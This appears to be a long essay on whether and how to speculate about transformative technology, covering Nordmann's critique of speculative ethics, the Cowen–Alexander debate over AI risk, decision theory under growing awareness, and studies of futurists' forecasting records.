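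Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888) contains both a dated detail about technology and a mistake about human happiness. Its hero wakes in the Boston of 2000 and finds that homes receive concert music by telephone from halls where musicians play day and night. The telephone line has dated, but people did want music at home and were glad to get it. The hero also says that his own generation would have thought human happiness complete if it could have provided such music. That belief was wrong, because people can be miserable with music playing at home, however it is delivered.

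But readers did find out, because they got the music and still wanted other things. Medieval peasants dreamed of a land with endless food and no work, and Bostrom observes that many people now have full fridges and complain of boredom. The dream was right about hunger but wrong to assume that plenty and leisure would be enough. In both cases people corrected the picture by living in part of it, and Adorno's argument gives us no reason to expect that.

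His argument is stronger where a change would remove the means of correction. If a society alters its members' desires to fit its picture of the good, no one will complain even if the picture is wrong. Bostrom allows for this in the letter, where he warns that "fools will build fools' paradises" and advises people to wait until they are wise enough. People have little to fear from a picture of the future while they can still be dissatisfied with it and are free to change it, but they would need to be much surer of it before editing that dissatisfaction away.

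## Whether deep uncertainty is a reason to stop speculating

Adorno distrusted pictures of a good future because of the desires behind them. Other critics object to pictures of any distant future, good or bad, when nobody knows enough to judge how likely it is. Some of these critics want ethicists to study existing technologies instead, while others want people to keep developing new technology and stop arguing about where it might lead.

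### From "if" to "then"

In the early 2000s, governments spent heavily on nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre. Enthusiasts expected it to let people live indefinitely or join their brains to machines, and philosophers began to debate who would have a right to such things. In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that much of this debate rested on a bad inference.

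The inference begins with something that might happen and ends with something people must do now. One of Nordmann's examples is the claim that if engineers can connect brains directly to machines, people need protection against machines that read minds. The connection is only a possibility in the first half of the sentence, but the second half treats it as already on its way. Nordmann called this "foreshortening the conditional". His example about ageing shows the step most clearly:

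- If people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the means was tantamount to murder.
- So anyone who questions whether research will conquer ageing is complicit in murder.

Nordmann accepted the first statement. The second doesn't follow, because the question about murder arises only if the research succeeds. If the research has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, the chance that anyone will ever have to answer the question is at most one in a thousand.

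A mere possibility can still justify acting now. A town beside a river buys sandbags in a dry year because it couldn't get them in time once the water rose. But the town has some idea of how often the river floods and how much damage a flood does, and the argument about ageing includes no such estimates.

Nordmann contrasted these arguments with the response to global warming. When people heard that the Netherlands might be under water within a few decades if the trend continued, they asked whether the trend was real and what could stop it, rather than starting work on the ethics of life under water. They could look for answers to both questions in present conditions.

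Some of the forecasts he criticised did start from a measured trend. The minutes of one workshop recorded that paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain interface in 2002, and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, in 2006. At a similar rate of progress, according to the minutes, they might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. But "a similar rate" could mean gaining the same number of bits each year, which would have brought patients to about 22 letters a minute in 2020. It could also mean multiplying their speed by twenty every four years, in which case they would have reached 750 letters a minute, roughly the speed of speech, by about 2013.

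Nordmann doubted there was any trend to extend, because controlling a device by concentrating is very different from communicating a thought. In 2023 two Californian teams reported implants that let people who had lost intelligible speech communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The forecast was too early, but it was closer than a reader of Nordmann would have expected. His distinction still holds, since these implants pick up the brain's instructions to the speech muscles rather than thoughts.

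Nordmann also criticised Bostrom, who had written that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence is making a big assumption that could well be false. Nordmann thought Bostrom was treating an outcome as likely just because nobody could rule it out, and compared this with creationists who demand equal standing for their doctrine because biologists lack absolute proof. That would be a bad inference, but Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility. AI has since advanced much faster than most people expected in 2007, so this was good advice.

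### Whether ethical attention is scarce

Nordmann's second argument would apply even to a careful forecast. He wrote that ethical concern "is a scarce resource and must not be squandered on incredible futures". While philosophers discussed machines that read thoughts, surgeons were already using deep-brain stimulation, which relieves tremor or severe depression through electrodes in the brain. Switching the device on or off can also change a patient's mood immediately, and Nordmann thought this treatment deserved the attention that imaginary devices were getting.

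Nordmann repeated the complaint in *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009), written with Arie Rip, who studies technology policy. They recalled that in 2003 three Toronto researchers had warned of a shortage of work on the ethics of nanotechnology. Six years later there was a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports, but Nordmann and Rip thought most of this work was too futuristic and made "a plea for less speculation".

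They also thought that promoters encouraged the speculation. The most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical debate about it, because a philosopher who worries about a device makes it seem more credible. Few institutions check the promoters' promises or hold anyone to account for them. Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, which describes a meeting near Edinburgh, reports that Nordmann wanted historians and statisticians to examine Kurzweil's claims about exponential growth. He also wanted scientists to say publicly which things are physically possible and which of those anyone could build.

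The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that people should focus on whatever has the most value at stake, not on the amount of speculation involved. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough. She also thought that keeping speculative scenarios out of ethics would leave science without guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical work.

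Suppose one disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people, while an existing problem is certain to kill 600. The disaster's expected toll is 1,000 deaths, so it is the larger problem even though it will probably never happen. But suppose a year's work could either prevent half the deaths from the existing problem or reduce the chance of the disaster by a tenth. The first option would save 300 people and the second an expected 100, so the existing problem would take priority. If the work could halve the chance of the disaster, it would save an expected 500 people, and the disaster would take priority instead.

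Roache's reply therefore shows that nobody should ignore a scenario just because it is improbable. It doesn't show that philosophers in 2007 should have been writing about mind-reading machines, because that depends on what their writing could have changed. That may have been very little, since nobody yet knew how to build such a machine.

Nordmann and Rip's count of publications also suggests that attention is less scarce than they thought. Ethical writing on nanotechnology grew quickly once there was money and interest, and some of the people drawn to the subject by mind-reading machines would probably never have written about electrodes for treating tremor. The time of legislators and the public is harder to increase, so the complaint is stronger when speculation competes for their time.

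### Examining visions instead of believing them

One response to Nordmann is to keep discussing such futures without treating them as forecasts. Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher who works on technology assessment, pointed out that ethical judgements about a technology depend on assumptions about what it will do. Ethicists can't avoid these assumptions, but they can examine them. Grunwald proposed replacing speculative ethics with "explorative philosophy". Faced with a vision of machines that read thoughts, an explorative philosopher would ask which parts rest on evidence and which on hope, what its promoters want, and what they take a human being to be.

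Nordmann himself accepted much of this. He did not object to philosophers' thought experiments, because philosophers can learn from imagining an evil demon or a brain in a vat without believing in either. He also recommended that people assess visions of the future as claims on the present by asking how credible they are and what problem they would solve.

His remarks on human enhancement show what such an examination can find. He thought that nobody can intelligibly imagine a better kind of human being as a whole, and asked whether a crowd of Gandhis and Martin Luther Kings might start beating each other up. People who want enhancement therefore divide a person into functions and ask for improvements to each, such as longer life, higher jumps and less sleep. He noticed that engineers improve products the same way. This is a good criticism of these wishes, but some of them are still intelligible.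 Someone who wants to stop having migraines can compare life with and without them, and doesn't need to imagine a new kind of human being.

In *Responsibility through Anticipation*, Urueña (2022) argued that Nordmann had too narrow an idea of what people do when they think about the future. They may try to predict it or plan for it, but they may also explore several versions of it, or interpret and criticise the visions others promote. Urueña agreed that treating the future as already known can make one version seem inevitable and hide what is happening now. He saw this as a reason to interpret and criticise such visions more, since doing so can expose those mistakes.

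There is also a practical reason not to wait, which David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easiest to change when it is new, but that is when people know least about its effects. By the time they know them, they may have built so much around the technology that changing it is very hard. Nordmann wrote with some approval of ethicists who wait for a real issue to appear, as they did with the toxicity of nanoparticles. Waiting may have worked well enough there, because a factory can stop using a harmful particle, but it would work badly for a technology that people could not withdraw.

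Early speculation can also raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues this from the history of environmental ethics, and adds that speculation can reveal neglected values and new ways to frame a problem.

However, examining a vision's assumptions does not show how probable the vision is. A critic in 1914 could have shown that the science behind Wells's atomic bomb was partly invented, since it relied on an imaginary element, but aircraft did later drop atomic bombs on cities, as he had imagined.

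### Cowen's agnosticism about AI

The economist Tyler Cowen made a different case against speculation in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). Nordmann wanted people to pay less attention to remote technologies, but Cowen was writing about one that had arrived. He thought AI would overturn a great deal and that nobody could foresee how.

His main evidence was historical. He argued that nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea what it would lead to, and he counted both the scientific revolution and the works of Lenin and Hitler among its results. He said the same of fire and fossil fuels. He therefore recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, treating every specific scenario as unlikely, including the one in which artificial general intelligence destroys humanity. The Free Press' *There Is No Turning Back on AI* explains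 artificial general intelligence as AI indistinguishable from human intelligence.

Cowen also thought that people who argue about such scenarios become pessimistic because destruction is easier to describe than a working future. A working future has many parts that must fit together, and the longer people talk, the harder it becomes to see how they would. So people can argue themselves into expecting disaster without learning anything about the world.

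This is a plausible account of a bias, and it would explain why dystopias are easier to write than utopias. But Cowen's premise was that destroying is easier than creating, and if this is true of the world as well as of stories, it is a reason to expect more destruction. A vase can break in many ways, and worrying about one on the edge of a shelf isn't a mistake just because a broken vase is easy to imagine.

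He still supported work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want, and had helped to fund some of it. He expected critics to ask whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land safely. He answered that people cannot choose to stay on the ground, because the long period without radical technological change was ending anyway. He thought they should therefore "take the plunge" and at least get something in return.

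The point about the plane is his best, because critics can forget that waiting also has unknown results. But it doesn't show that going ahead is better than waiting. To argue that, Cowen relied on forecasts. He expected AI's benefits to considerably outweigh its harms, thought it might prolong American leadership in the world, and saw no prospect of an international agreement to slow down. These are claims about the medium term, which he had just said nobody predicts well. If he was entitled to make such claims, so were his opponents, and everyone would have to compare the evidence.

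Someone who really couldn't foresee anything would have no more reason to plunge than to wait, as Bostrom's point about steering implies.

### Why not knowing does not make a future safe

Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea how a situation will go, it will be fine. Cowen had not said this explicitly, but Alexander inferred it from Cowen's advice to go ahead and his description of the danger as a "distant possibility".

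Alexander asked readers to imagine astronomers seeing a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but that would not reassure anyone. He then considered three possible better versions of Cowen's argument.

One argument is that very few things have ever threatened to kill everybody, so people should start from a low probability and require strong evidence to raise it. But the starting probability depends on which cases people count. About a hundred major inventions since farming began have not killed humanity, which suggests a rate near zero. Alexander could also count about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a rate near 100 per cent. The second count is doubtful, since *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* seem to have lived in East Africa together for about half a million years. He argued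 that anyone using either count must explain why AI belongs with those cases, and that Cowen had not done so.

Another argument is that there are many possible futures, so each must be improbable. By this reasoning, if the starship could do a hundred things and one of them is killing everyone, the chance of that is 1 per cent. The estimate would then fall whenever someone thought of another harmless thing the aliens could do, such as handing out gingerbread cookies, even though the danger hadn't changed. The Londoner's list of ways for London to grow had the same problem.

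The last is that people should treat a danger as impossible until somebody proves it is real. Alexander compared this to early advice about the coronavirus, when some doctors took the lack of evidence that it spread between people as evidence that it didn't, though nobody had yet studied the question.

These replies defeat the arguments they address, but Alexander's own rule for complete ignorance is no better. He thought that someone who knows nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50 per cent. But if bloxors must be exactly one of greeblic, plonic or drinnish, his rule gives each option 50 per cent, so the three add up to 150 per cent rather than 100. Giving each a third instead would make the probability depend again on which options are listed.

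He did not apply this rule to AI. After thinking about it at length, he gave human extinction from AI a probability of 33 per cent, and he asked Cowen for his own figure. For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* adds that Cowen had also called recent progress in AI unpredictable, although some people had predicted it and were now worried about control. Their success is a reason to listen to them, but they mostly predicted what the systems would be able to do. Cowen's example of printing is about the harder question of what the systems will lead to.

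### Keeping some probability back

Roache and Alexander both rely on expected value, the probability-weighted total that Paul's prospective parent was supposed to calculate. Calculating it seems to require a complete list of outcomes. If transformative change will bring things nobody can yet describe, the list is incomplete.

A simple repair is to reserve some probability for a catch-all, which covers every outcome not on the list. Suppose officials considering a new technology think there is a 50 per cent chance that it is very useful, a 30 per cent chance that it is slightly useful and a 20 per cent chance that it is harmful. They then admit that something else may happen and reserve 20 per cent for it. The three original outcomes now share 80 per cent, so the officials multiply each probability by 0.8 and get 40, 24 and 16 per cent.

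Later, somebody notices a fourth possibility, and the officials give it 5 per cent. They can take this from the reserve, which falls to 15 per cent, and leave the other figures unchanged.

| Outcome | Complete list assumed | With 20% kept back | Fourth outcome, taken from the reserve | Fourth outcome, no reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very useful | 50% | 40% | 40% | 47.5% |
| Slightly useful | 30% | 24% | 24% | 28.5% |
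| Harmful | 20% | 16% | 16% | 19% |
| Fourth outcome | – | – | 5% | 5% |
| Catch-all | – | 20% | 15% | – |

The probabilities of the first three outcomes stay in the ratio 5:3:2 throughout. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2010) proposes that such ratios should stay the same whenever people become aware of new outcomes. Its model has no catch-all, so, as in the last column, the new outcome's probability comes from reducing the probability of each old outcome by the same proportion.

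The name comes from Bayesian learning, the standard method of revising probabilities given new evidence. When evidence rules out an outcome, a Bayesian removes it and scales up the probabilities of the others, keeping their ratios the same. If the officials in the last column ruled out the fourth outcome, they would divide 47.5, 28.5 and 19 by 0.95 and return to 50, 30 and 20. Becoming aware of the fourth outcome reverses this calculation.

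Karni and Vierø derived the rule from conditions on people's choices. One of these is that if two options differ only in outcomes people already knew about, anyone who preferred one option before the discovery should still prefer it afterwards.

They also distinguished several kinds of discovery. In their model, a possible state of the world specifies what every available action would lead to. Suppose a doctor has two treatments, and each may cure the patient or do nothing. There are 2 × 2 = 4 states. If the doctor learns that either treatment may cause a rash, each has three possible results, and there are 3 × 3 = 9 states. This discovery expands the doctor's list of states, as the possible sale of the flat expanded the tenant's. If the doctor instead discovers a third treatment, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, but the list has only been refined, because each of the original four states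 has split in two according to whether the new treatment would work.

Their historical example of a new result is Columbus, who must have considered drowning, turning back and reaching India, but could not have considered finding a new continent. People may also know about an action and a result without connecting them. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without realizing that the water bred the mosquitoes that spread yellow fever.

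The rule does not determine how probable a new outcome is. Karni and Vierø thought this was no worse than ordinary Bayesian learning, which doesn't determine the probabilities people start with. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the rule would not have helped the officials decide whether the right figure was 5 or 15 per cent, or whether 20 per cent was a sensible reserve.

### When a new possibility changes the old odds

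*Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, by Steele and Stefánsson, argues that the old ratios should sometimes change. In one example, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, a possibility that had not occurred to you.

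If you had thought an affair four times as likely as a warm friendship, then under reverse Bayesianism you would add the party as a possibility and keep that ratio the same. But warm friends would plan a party together, and the party would explain the lie about working late, so you should now think a friendship more likely, relative to an affair, than you did before.

A larger example comes from physics. Before Einstein, physicists could already ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. When they learned of his special theory of relativity, they had a new theory to consider, and they also changed their minds about the answer to that old question.

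Defenders of the rule can reply that these cases have two stages. You first become aware of the party, with the old ratios unchanged, and then you learn something from it in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson found this artificial, because nothing happens between the stages that you could have learned from. They seem right about the party, since you change your mind as soon as you understand the suggestion.

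Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the process differently, in response to counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. A coin can illustrate this kind of counterexample. You think that heads and tails are equally likely and that the tails side always shows a lion, so heads and a lion are equally likely too. Then you realise that some coins have a castle instead of the lion. If heads must stay as likely as both tails and a lion, then a lion must be as likely as tails, which leaves no probability for the castle. Roussos concludes that people need a theory of how their set of possibilities changes before they can say which probability ratios to preserve.

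Karni, with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), also relaxed the rule so that a discovery can rule out some old possibilities as well as add new ones. The relaxed rule covers a discovery that shows an old theory to be impossible, but not the surprise party, which makes an affair less likely without ruling it out.

Transformative change will probably produce many cases like the party. Suppose the Londoner of 1800 thinks the city is twice as likely to have more clerks in 2000 as to have fewer, because trade is growing. Someone then explains software. The number of clerks must still rise, fall or stay the same, so the Londoner has no new outcome to add, but now has a reason to reconsider the odds. A catch-all could not have prepared the Londoner for this, because it reserves probability for missing outcomes, and the Londoner was missing an idea that bears on the odds of the outcomes already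 listed.

### When the catch-all decides the choice

Even if the officials are content with 20 per cent for the catch-all, they still have to give it a value. Suppose that introducing the technology is worth 10 if it is very useful, 5 if it is slightly useful and −10 if it is harmful, and that holding it back is worth 2 in each case. The listed outcomes then contribute:

- Introduce: (0.40 × 10) + (0.24 × 5) + (0.16 × −10) = 3.6.
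- Hold back: 0.80 × 2 = 1.6.

Introducing the technology is ahead by 2 points. The remaining 20 per cent of the probability belongs to outcomes nobody has described. If these would be just as good or bad whatever the officials did, they would not affect the choice. But if they would be more than 10 points worse on average with the technology than without it, they would reduce its lead by more than 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, and holding back would be better.

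If the officials reserve 5 per cent of the probability for unlisted outcomes, those outcomes would have to be 47.5 points worse to change the decision. If they reserve 50 per cent, 2.5 points would be enough. So the more honest the officials are about their ignorance, the more their choice depends on the part of the calculation they know least about.

Karni and Vierø (2016) later extended their theory to people who expect to discover things they can't now imagine. The extended theory gives a way to infer from people's choices how likely they think such discoveries are, and what value they place on consequences that nobody can describe and that may not exist. This could show whether the officials are hopeful or fearful about the unknown, but not which they ought to be, because a timid official and a bold one could both satisfy the theory and choose differently.

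Perhaps the officials should use a range instead of a single figure. Karni and Vierø's earlier paper describes a result by the economist Asen Kochov, in which a person who knows that their view of the world may be incomplete has a set of probability assignments rather than one. Philosophers call such beliefs imprecise. Suppose the officials think the reserve should be somewhere between 5 and 50 per cent, and that unlisted outcomes would be 20 points worse if they introduced the technology. Introducing it is then ahead by about 1.4 points if the reserve is 5 per cent but behind by 2 points if it is 20 per cent, so their beliefs do not favour either choice.

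The officials could follow a cautious rule and choose whatever does best under the least favourable assignment, which here means holding the technology back. But this assumes that most of the unlisted dangers come from using the technology. Cowen's remark about the plane applies to this assumption, since a world that holds back may also meet disasters nobody has listed, such as a plague the technology would have cured. If the officials allow for equally bad surprises either way, the cautious rule may not help them.

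In a series of essays in 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that this problem is especially serious for people who want to do the most good for everyone, including people in the distant future. They are only dimly aware of nearly all the consequences they care about, so they may have no grounds for ranking one action above another. His argument is less worrying for someone choosing between two headache treatments, because the unlisted outcomes are probably few and most would appear soon enough for the doctor to respond.

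In a note he describes as preliminary, the economist Burkhard Schipper (2025) combines imprecise probabilities with growing awareness. He considers a person who has several probability assignments, trusts some more than others, and acts on the one she trusts most. When she becomes aware of something new, she revises all of them, along with her confidence in each, and again picks the one she trusts most. Suppose she was 51 per cent confident in odds of 5:3:2 and 49 per cent in odds of 2:3:5. A very small shift in confidence would make her switch, and to an observer she would seem to have reversed her opinions. Schipper suggests this model may fit the transformative experiences Paul describes, after which people sometimes abandon their old view altogether.

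### What more speculation would do

Adding to the list can change what the officials ought to do, though Nordmann and Cowen would both have them stop. Suppose somebody thinks of a disaster, worth −100, that has a 5 per cent chance of happening if the officials introduce the technology. If they held it back, this outcome would be worth 2, like the others. The score for introducing it falls from 3.6 to −1.4, and the score for holding it back rises slightly, from 1.6 to 1.7. If the rest of the reserve favours neither side, speculating has kept the officials from introducing a technology they should hold back.

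The result would be different if the reserve also contained an unlisted benefit that was just as likely and worth +100. With both on the list, introducing the technology would score 3.6 and holding back 1.8, so the original decision would be right. If Cowen is right that destruction is easier to describe, people will tend to think of the disaster and miss the benefit. The officials would then hold back, which is a worse choice than they would have made without speculating. They could correct this by also looking for unlisted benefits, but that would take longer.

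## What past forecasts and detailed scenarios show

Before Cowen recommended agnosticism about AI, he reasonably asked people who write about the distant future how good past thinkers were at predicting it. He added that nobody should answer by looking only at people who are famous for getting some big things right. Karnofsky tried to meet that condition in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. The answer mattered to him because he had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and readers often replied that such forecasts never work.

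### Three science-fiction writers

Karnofsky wanted people who had made many predictions about technology but were famous for something else. He picked Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because he vaguely remembered that people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction. Since they were famous for their stories, he asked the research consultancy Arb to search only their nonfiction. Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of their nonfiction, and pulled out every prediction it could find that related to technology. Graders marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous and scored its difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something no trend pointed to.

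The table gives the results for predictions made at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky left ambiguous cases and near misses out of his percentages, but in the last column they are counted as failures.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous cases | Hit rate if they count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
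| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov got 10 difficult predictions right and 11 wrong. In 1964 he correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He wrongly expected cars to travel a foot or two off the ground. Heinlein got one difficult prediction right and 16 wrong. Some of his other correct predictions were safe, such as his prediction that nobody would have invented time travel.

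Karnofsky judged the three mediocre but not hopeless. He thought that if today's forecasts about AI are only as good as Asimov's, people should still take them seriously. That is reasonable up to a point, but he admitted that he had no benchmark for calling their record "fine". Nobody knows how many of these predictions another well-read person of 1964 would have got right, and a hit rate means little without some measure of how hard the questions were. Caplan, for instance, reports that he has won all 23 of his settled public bets. He mostly wins by waiting for somebody to make a rash claim and betting against it, so his perfect record gives almost no information about what the future will be like.

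The raw grades Arb published show how much a forecast's grade depends on its wording. In a 1986 book about life in 2019, Clarke remarked that since the military was now paying for robots, people should start worrying about a higher level of values. A grader marked this correct but added that it was "almost too vague to mean anything".

Another sentence in the book predicts that the descendants of factory robots will take better jobs, including undersea exploration, heavy construction, crime fighting, inspecting nuclear plants and keeping people company. Arb counted each job as a separate prediction and marked the first four right and the last wrong. A grader who treated the sentence as one prediction would have recorded a single partial success. The number of predictions depends on how the grader divides up the text, just as the Londoner's odds depended on how someone divided up the possibilities.

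The predictions were also hard to grade because most had no date. Arb generally gave these the average time span of the author's dated predictions. Clarke once wrote that the time would certainly come when surgeons could operate a world away from their patients. Arb assigned this to 1997 and marked it wrong, commenting that such surgery was "rare and dodgy". In 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gall bladder of a patient in Strasbourg. Clarke had predicted only that surgeons would be *able* to do this, so a lenient grader could have marked it correct.

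Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to judge. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that Karnofsky then helped to run, points out that a government may stop reliably measuring something before a forecast about it falls due.

### How a harsher grader gets a lower score

A much stricter review started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. The reviewer read predictions exactly as written, did not score claims that something "may" happen, and counted near misses as misses. Among the futurists who had made enough checkable predictions, Patrick Dixon scored highest, at 10 per cent. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent on the part of his 1997 book that the reviewer read. Several others got no score because their predictions were too vague or concerned dates too far ahead.

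Kurzweil's predictions have been graded more often than anyone else's, and the scores vary widely. Kurzweil himself counted 127 of 147 (86 per cent) as correct or essentially correct. A harsh reviewer graded a list of his predictions from Wikipedia and found 4 of 59 (7 per cent) correct.

Two other projects asked volunteers to grade predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. Karnofsky reports that for 2009 they found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For 2019, the false side led by almost three to one, and 52 per cent of the votes were for "false", though volunteers could skip any prediction. The harsh reviewer averaged the votes for each of the 105 predictions. Only 3 averaged out as "true", although 12 per cent of the votes had been for "true", and he took this as proof that Karnofsky had been too kind to Kurzweil. But only about 30 per cent of the predictions averaged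 out as "false", compared with 52 per cent of the votes. Averaging pulls predictions away from both ends of the scale, so the volunteers' data can't support a very exact verdict either way.

How partial successes are counted can change a score by ten points, even when everyone agrees on the facts. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its score is 48 per cent if only full hits count, 57 per cent if partial hits get half credit, and 59 per cent if partial hits are dropped, as Karnofsky dropped his ambiguous cases.

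Hit rates also don't measure how confident the forecaster was. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener forecast the next 33 years. Some people call Kahn a father of scenario analysis (Open Philanthropy, 2017). A later study judged about 45 per cent of the book's technology forecasts accurate. Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser interpreted Kahn and Wiener as 90 to 95 per cent confident, and concluded that they were grossly overconfident. Karnofsky replied that overconfidence and a lack of insight are separate faults.

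The separation matters for anyone deciding what to do with a forecast. One common score, the Brier score, takes the gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), squares it, and averages the results, so a lower score is better. Suppose 45 per cent of a writer's predictions come true:

- If the writer gave each one a probability of 0.9, the score is (0.45 × 0.1²) + (0.55 × 0.9²) = 0.45.
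- If the writer gave each one 0.45, it is (0.45 × 0.55²) + (0.55 × 0.45²) ≈ 0.25.

Somebody who knew nothing and answered 0.5 every time would also score 0.25, so a reader who believed the confident writer would have done much worse than one who gave every prediction even odds. The second writer's score looks no better than ignorance, but it doesn't account for how difficult the questions were. If a typical prediction of that kind had only a 5 per cent chance of coming true, a list on which 45 per cent come true is very valuable, and Karnofsky is right to want it.

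The harsh reviewer also found a few people with better records, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his 2004 predictions right, and the executives who ran Microsoft in the 1990s. He thought they succeeded because they knew their subject in depth, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything. But he chose them from memory because he already believed they had done well, so he would have missed people who knew just as much and guessed wrong. Cowen warned against this kind of selection.

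### Twenty-five years of world politics

A fairer test records forecasts from experts and non-experts in advance, then compares them with what happens. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected such forecasts in 1988 and 1997 as a sideline to a larger project on political judgement, and the last outcomes were known in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*.

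Forecasters gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years on two subjects: which countries would officially declare that they had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion, and which countries' borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues picked these subjects because they change slowly, which gives forecasters what they call a sporting chance. They also required that between 5 and 25 per cent of cases would change over 25 years, so that the answers would be neither hopeless to predict nor obvious. They counted people as experts if they had postgraduate training in a relevant field and considered the topic central to their professional identity.

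*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* scores forecasters on how well they ranked the cases. For nuclear weapons, the score is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a country that became a declared nuclear power than to one that didn't. Guessing at random would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Looking 25 years ahead, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. Borders were harder to forecast. The score was 0.86 even at 5 years, and specialists did no better than generalists. Accuracy also fell faster as the time horizon grew.

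So deep knowledge helped with one of the two subjects, which partly supports the harsh reviewer's theory. This result is also good evidence against the claim that nobody can foresee anything in politics 25 years ahead.

This evidence is limited in several ways. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that it was easy to see that Pakistan was a greater risk than Iceland. Very few countries declared and tested nuclear weapons in those years (India and Pakistan in 1998, North Korea in 2006), so the scores depend heavily on how forecasters ranked a few countries. A ranking score also ignores the size of the probabilities. A forecaster who gave Pakistan 20 per cent and Iceland 1 per cent would score the same on that pair as one who gave them 99 and 98. The researchers also list small samples, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule among the study's defects.

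They also rescored the forecasts against hypothetical histories. The experts' lead grew if Iran had got the bomb before 2022, but disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Ordinary scoring uses only what actually happened, so a forecaster who wisely feared something that nearly happened gets no credit for it.

### Why a detailed story is almost always wrong

The forecasters in Tetlock's study answered separate questions, but a scenario combines many claims, and each addition makes the whole less probable. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each is 80 per cent likely given that the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, so the story is probably false even though each step was likely.

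Detail makes a story more convincing, even though adding detail can't make it more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the probability of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union the next year. Some judged the break alone, and others judged a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the break. The second group gave the higher probability, although the break happens in every future where both events happen. The invasion made the break easier to believe by giving a reason for it.

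Scenario writers reply that they write out the whole story to test whether its steps fit together, not to assert that all of it will happen. A person can believe that AI will soon do most office work, that few people will lose their jobs, and that companies will save a great deal on wages. If they discuss each belief in a separate section of an essay, they may not notice that the three are hard to reconcile until they try to describe a single month in which all of them are true.

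This is a good defence. The author already agrees that the story is improbable, so a critic now has to show that two parts of it conflict, or that a step is much less likely than the author thinks.

By the same arithmetic, a scenario still has some predictive value. In the ten-step story, the chances that the first step holds, that the first two both hold, and so on add up to 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 3.6, which is the average number of steps that events follow before they first depart from the story. Its beginning therefore deserves more trust than its end, though readers usually remember the end.

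An unlikely scenario can also have a likely outcome, because many other scenarios may lead to the same outcome. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year. The risk accumulates, as it did for the generations of ems that might seize human property, so the chance of at least one war in a century is about 63 per cent if the years are independent. Any particular account of how the war began, including its date and cause, might have a one in ten thousand chance of being correct. A critic who dismissed each account as far-fetched would be right about each one but would badly underestimate the overall risk. This doesn't show that any given outcome can be reached in many ways, so a writer who relies on this argument should be able to sketch a second way.

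### *What 2026 Looks Like*

The scenario people most often cite as a success is *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo posted online in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo had trained as a philosopher and later worked at OpenAI. He wrote the most plausible history of 2022 that he could, then took it as given and wrote 2023, and so on to 2026. He observed that authors usually arrange events to reach an ending they already know, whereas real events have no planned ending. He planned to continue past 2026 but published the first five years to get comments.

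Several of his claims can now be set beside what happened.

| What Kokotajlo described | What happened |
|---|---|
| In 2022 companies tune large models to work as chatbots, which people enjoy but intellectuals find shallow | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 |
| In 2023 the hype is "insane", and writers argue bitterly over whether the models really understand anything | They did |
| By 2024 the largest training run has used about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetical operations | Outside estimates for the largest model of late 2023 come to about the same |
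| In 2024 hype fades and the number of chatbot users grows more slowly | ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled that year |
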